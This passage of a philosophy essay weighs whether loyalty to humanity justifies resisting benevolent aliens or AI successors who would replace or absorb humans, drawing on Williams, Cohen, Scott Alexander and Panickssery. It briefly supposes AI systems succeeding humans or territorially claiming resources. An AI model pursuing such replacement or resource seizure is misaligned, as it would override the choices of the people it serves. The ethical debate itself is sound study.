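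The omission matters because self-interest no longer gives us an obvious reason to object. People would survive the treatment, might be happier for it, and would not want to reverse it. Their contentment would prove little, though, if the aliens had produced it. If we still object, it must be because the aliens would be overriding our refusal or because something valuable would disappear. Rights can explain the objection about refusal, but loyalty to humanity is more useful for explaining why the loss would matter.

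Grau is less convincing about the impartial observer, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's experiences equally and whose preferences are supposed to show what is best. Williams thought that such a being would find the world's suffering unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that it would feel the world's happiness as well. Grau thinks the pleasure would be little consolation, and that we should not take advice from a being we cannot imagine staying sane. But people can compare others' suffering without feeling it all themselves, as hospital staff do when they decide which ward needs a doctor first. The worry applies better to beings who literally share what others feel, as the Superhappies do in Yudkowsky's story. Their distress at human pain might make them worse judges of whether our lives are worth living.

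### How much loyalty can justify

Savulescu later considered a milder defence of loyalty to humans in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016). The paper starts from the common belief that we may sometimes favour people with whom we have a special relationship. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, many people think you may save your brother. Being the same race as the person you saved would not justify such a choice. So a defender of loyalty to humans has to explain why shared humanity is more like a family tie than like shared race.

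The philosopher John Cottingham suggests that a partiality is justified if it belongs in nearly every plausible plan for a flourishing human life. Favoring one's family passes this test, but racism doesn't. Pugh and colleagues object that racism fails only because of facts that could have been different, and that it would still have been wrong if some racist society had flourished.

Their own suggestion is that humans share a history. Our ancestors developed the capacities that separate us from other animals together, and no other species took part. To see how much this could justify, they send a benevolent extraterrestrial into a burning building where you have time to save only one individual:

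- If the alternative is a permanently unconscious human, they think you must save the extraterrestrial, because it is a person and the human is not.
- If the alternative is an ordinary human, they think you might be permitted to save the human.

On this view, loyalty matters only after we have met our stricter duties to all persons, and even then it gives us only weak reasons. McMahan, who doubts that species membership matters at all, says that at most it could justify doing "marginally more" for humans. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account needs more defence and may turn out to be speciesism under another name. Their account also has the odd consequence that a mind formed by human books and conversation might have some claim to share our cultural history, whereas the visitors would have none.

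Loyalty also gives little protection if it works by giving human welfare extra weight. Suppose a loyal human counts each human's well-being ten times over. On the figures Hong uses, the resources that sustain one human could produce 1,000 times as much well-being for super-beneficiaries, so the loyal human would still have to give them up. A weight above 1,000 would let him keep them. But he would then have to rescue one human and leave 1,000 aliens to die, even if their lives were as good as ours, which is hard to distinguish from bigotry.

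G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of attachment, the kind that makes people unwilling to trade an old friend for a slightly better one. It does not depend on giving human welfare extra weight. If we could build a finer Great Pyramid only by demolishing the one at Giza, Cohen would say that the existing pyramid's value gives us a reason to leave it alone. A family might also keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they had around it, though nobody else would pay anything for it.

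Cohen thought humans were worth keeping both because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He would not want to eliminate all our faults, such as envy, partly because they belong to the creatures we cherish. Williams warned that the hope of improving humanity can be close to hatred of it. Pugh and colleagues reply that people can want to improve without hating what they are now, and that longer lives might preserve what we value in ourselves.

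Only one of Cohen's reasons applies to the visitors. They might want to preserve humans for our value, as we do the pyramid, but not because we are their own kind. Cohen also accepted that enough new value could outweigh either reason. Visitors who shared his view would regret replacing us, but they might still do it.

### Page, Musk and Panickssery

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander says he could take either man's side, depending on what the AIs were like. He would be more willing to accept successors who were conscious, distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy, but would not accept an unconscious machine that turned the galaxy into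 paperclips.

Even good successors still bother Alexander. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have their own hopes and dreams, but we might defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Page would want us to try. He adds that it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people.

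His explanation is that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. These rights belong to every person, so his argument gives humans no privilege that the aliens lack. He also says that if the aliens want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. This is a fair reply to invaders who want our resources, but it doesn't settle Williams's case, where the aliens neither enjoy removing us nor profit from it, and sincerely think it is for the best.

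Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force, but his argument from rights does not apply to that case. If everyone freely chose to merge or to have artificial children, replacement would violate nobody's rights. Someone might still feel that she had a reason to remain human and to persuade others to do the same.

Nina Panickssery, who opposes successionism, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that included only biological humans. She objects to AI successors because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She can accept very gradual improvement, in which each generation grows out of the last and endorses the change. She compares the kind of succession she rejects to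 chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, only for the llamas to become so clever and virtuous that they peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

Panickssery says that biology has hardwired a preference for her own kind into her. A biological origin alone does not justify the preference, since we may also have inherited an urge to hurt people who oppose us, and most of us try to restrain it. But a preference can matter whatever its origin. Most people want humanity to continue, and frustrating that wish would be bad for them. A utilitarian who counts preferences would have to count this one, but the preferences of a trillion digital minds who wanted our resources could outweigh ours.

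Another opponent of successionism therefore recommends "a certain territoriality", by which people may defend their own part of the universe and pursue their goals simply because those goals are theirs, even if somebody proves that another arrangement would be better. This would protect humans from the argument about total welfare. But one reader asked why an AI should not be equally territorial about everything within its reach, and the visitors could ask the same question.

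### Loyalty on the other side

If being human gives us a reason to side with humans, visitors must have the same kind of reason to side with their own kind. They could accept everything Williams says and conclude that they are more important to themselves. Williams's comparison with ethnic groups makes this problem worse, because conquerors have been at least as loyal to their own people as the conquered have been to theirs.

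Loyalty usually permits us to help our own people first, but not to take from others to help them. If your brother and two strangers are drowning, you may swim to your brother. But if the strangers are safe in their own boat, you may not throw them into the sea to give it to him. Similarly, loyalty may justify the visitors giving their medicine to their own sick before offering any to us, but it does not justify their taking our planet. Humans who refuse to join or to leave take nothing from the visitors, so loyalty can more easily justify their refusal.

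But this answer depends on knowing what belongs to whom, which Carlsmith admits is often hard to say. Each person's mind and body surely belong to that person, which is enough to rule out forced absorption. But if humans tried to keep the visitors away from every asteroid, loyalty to our own kind would not justify it, because we would need to show that the asteroids were ours.

The same limit applies to humans when they are the stronger side. In Lewis's novel, Weston wants to take Mars for humanity. Anyone who thinks loyalty entitles us to resist the visitors should agree that it entitles the Martians to resist Weston, even if he finds their huts primitive.

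### Whether both sides may fight

It can be true both that the visitors may take the Earth and that humans may stop them, because two people can each be permitted to do something that only one of them can achieve. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined two people who see a banknote lying in the road. Either may pick it up, and neither has to let the other take it. Permissions can also conflict this way when lives are at stake. Thomas Hobbes thought that a ruler could have the right to execute a man and that the man could still rightly resist, because nobody can be bound to let himself be killed.

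People who defend themselves do not always have to show that the other party is doing wrong. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that someone has pushed a man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you shift your awning, which would deflect him to his death. He has done nothing wrong, but Thomson thought you may kill him to save yourself. Michael Otsuka disagreed because he saw no important difference between killing the falling man and killing an innocent bystander to survive.

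If Thomson is right, the visitors' good intentions would not by themselves take away our right to resist. A good enough justification for their attack might, which is what Shalom and Steinhoff dispute in the case of the justified bomber. If Steinhoff is right, humans may fight even when the takeover is justified. But the visitors might also be free to continue, and the stronger side would presumably win. To show that the visitors must stop, we would have to show that they may not take the Earth at all.

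We would also have to decide whether to resist before we knew if the takeover was justified. Benevolent visitors and clever liars would make the same promises, and we would have no independent way to check them. It would be reasonable to defend ourselves against a stranger who approached with a syringe, refused to stop and said it was for our own good. If the stranger turned out to be a doctor with the only cure for a plague, we might regret having fought, but we would not have acted wrongly given what we knew.

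Even in self-defence, force must be necessary, and the harm it does must not be out of proportion to the harm it prevents. Alexander's microbe might fail both conditions. It would kill everyone aboard the fleet, including any children and any aliens who had opposed the invasion, and if the fleet carried the whole species, we would be exterminating a people to save our own. If disabling the engines would be enough, we should do that instead. In Williams's milder case, where the aliens only want to remove our prejudices and some of our customs, killing them would be harder to justify than sabotaging their equipment or hiding from them.

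Loyalty matters most for people who are not in danger themselves. Suppose the visitors exempt you and ask you to stay out of the way while they absorb your neighbours. If the takeover is wrong, you may defend your neighbours for the same reason that any outsider could, even an alien. If it is justified, an outsider should perhaps stand aside, and your ties to the victims may be the only thing that entitles you to help them. Many people think a mother could shield her son from a justified bombing raid even if a stranger should not interfere. Sharing a species is a much weaker tie than being someone's mother, but most humans would also be defending friends, towns and languages they loved.

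The same distinction applies to humans who side with the visitors. A woman who believes that the merged mind is better may join it and try to persuade her neighbours to do the same, and they have no right to keep her human for the sake of the species. But if they refuse and she helps the visitors assimilate them anyway, she forces the merger on them just as the visitors do. Her sincere belief that she is right gives her no authority to choose for them.
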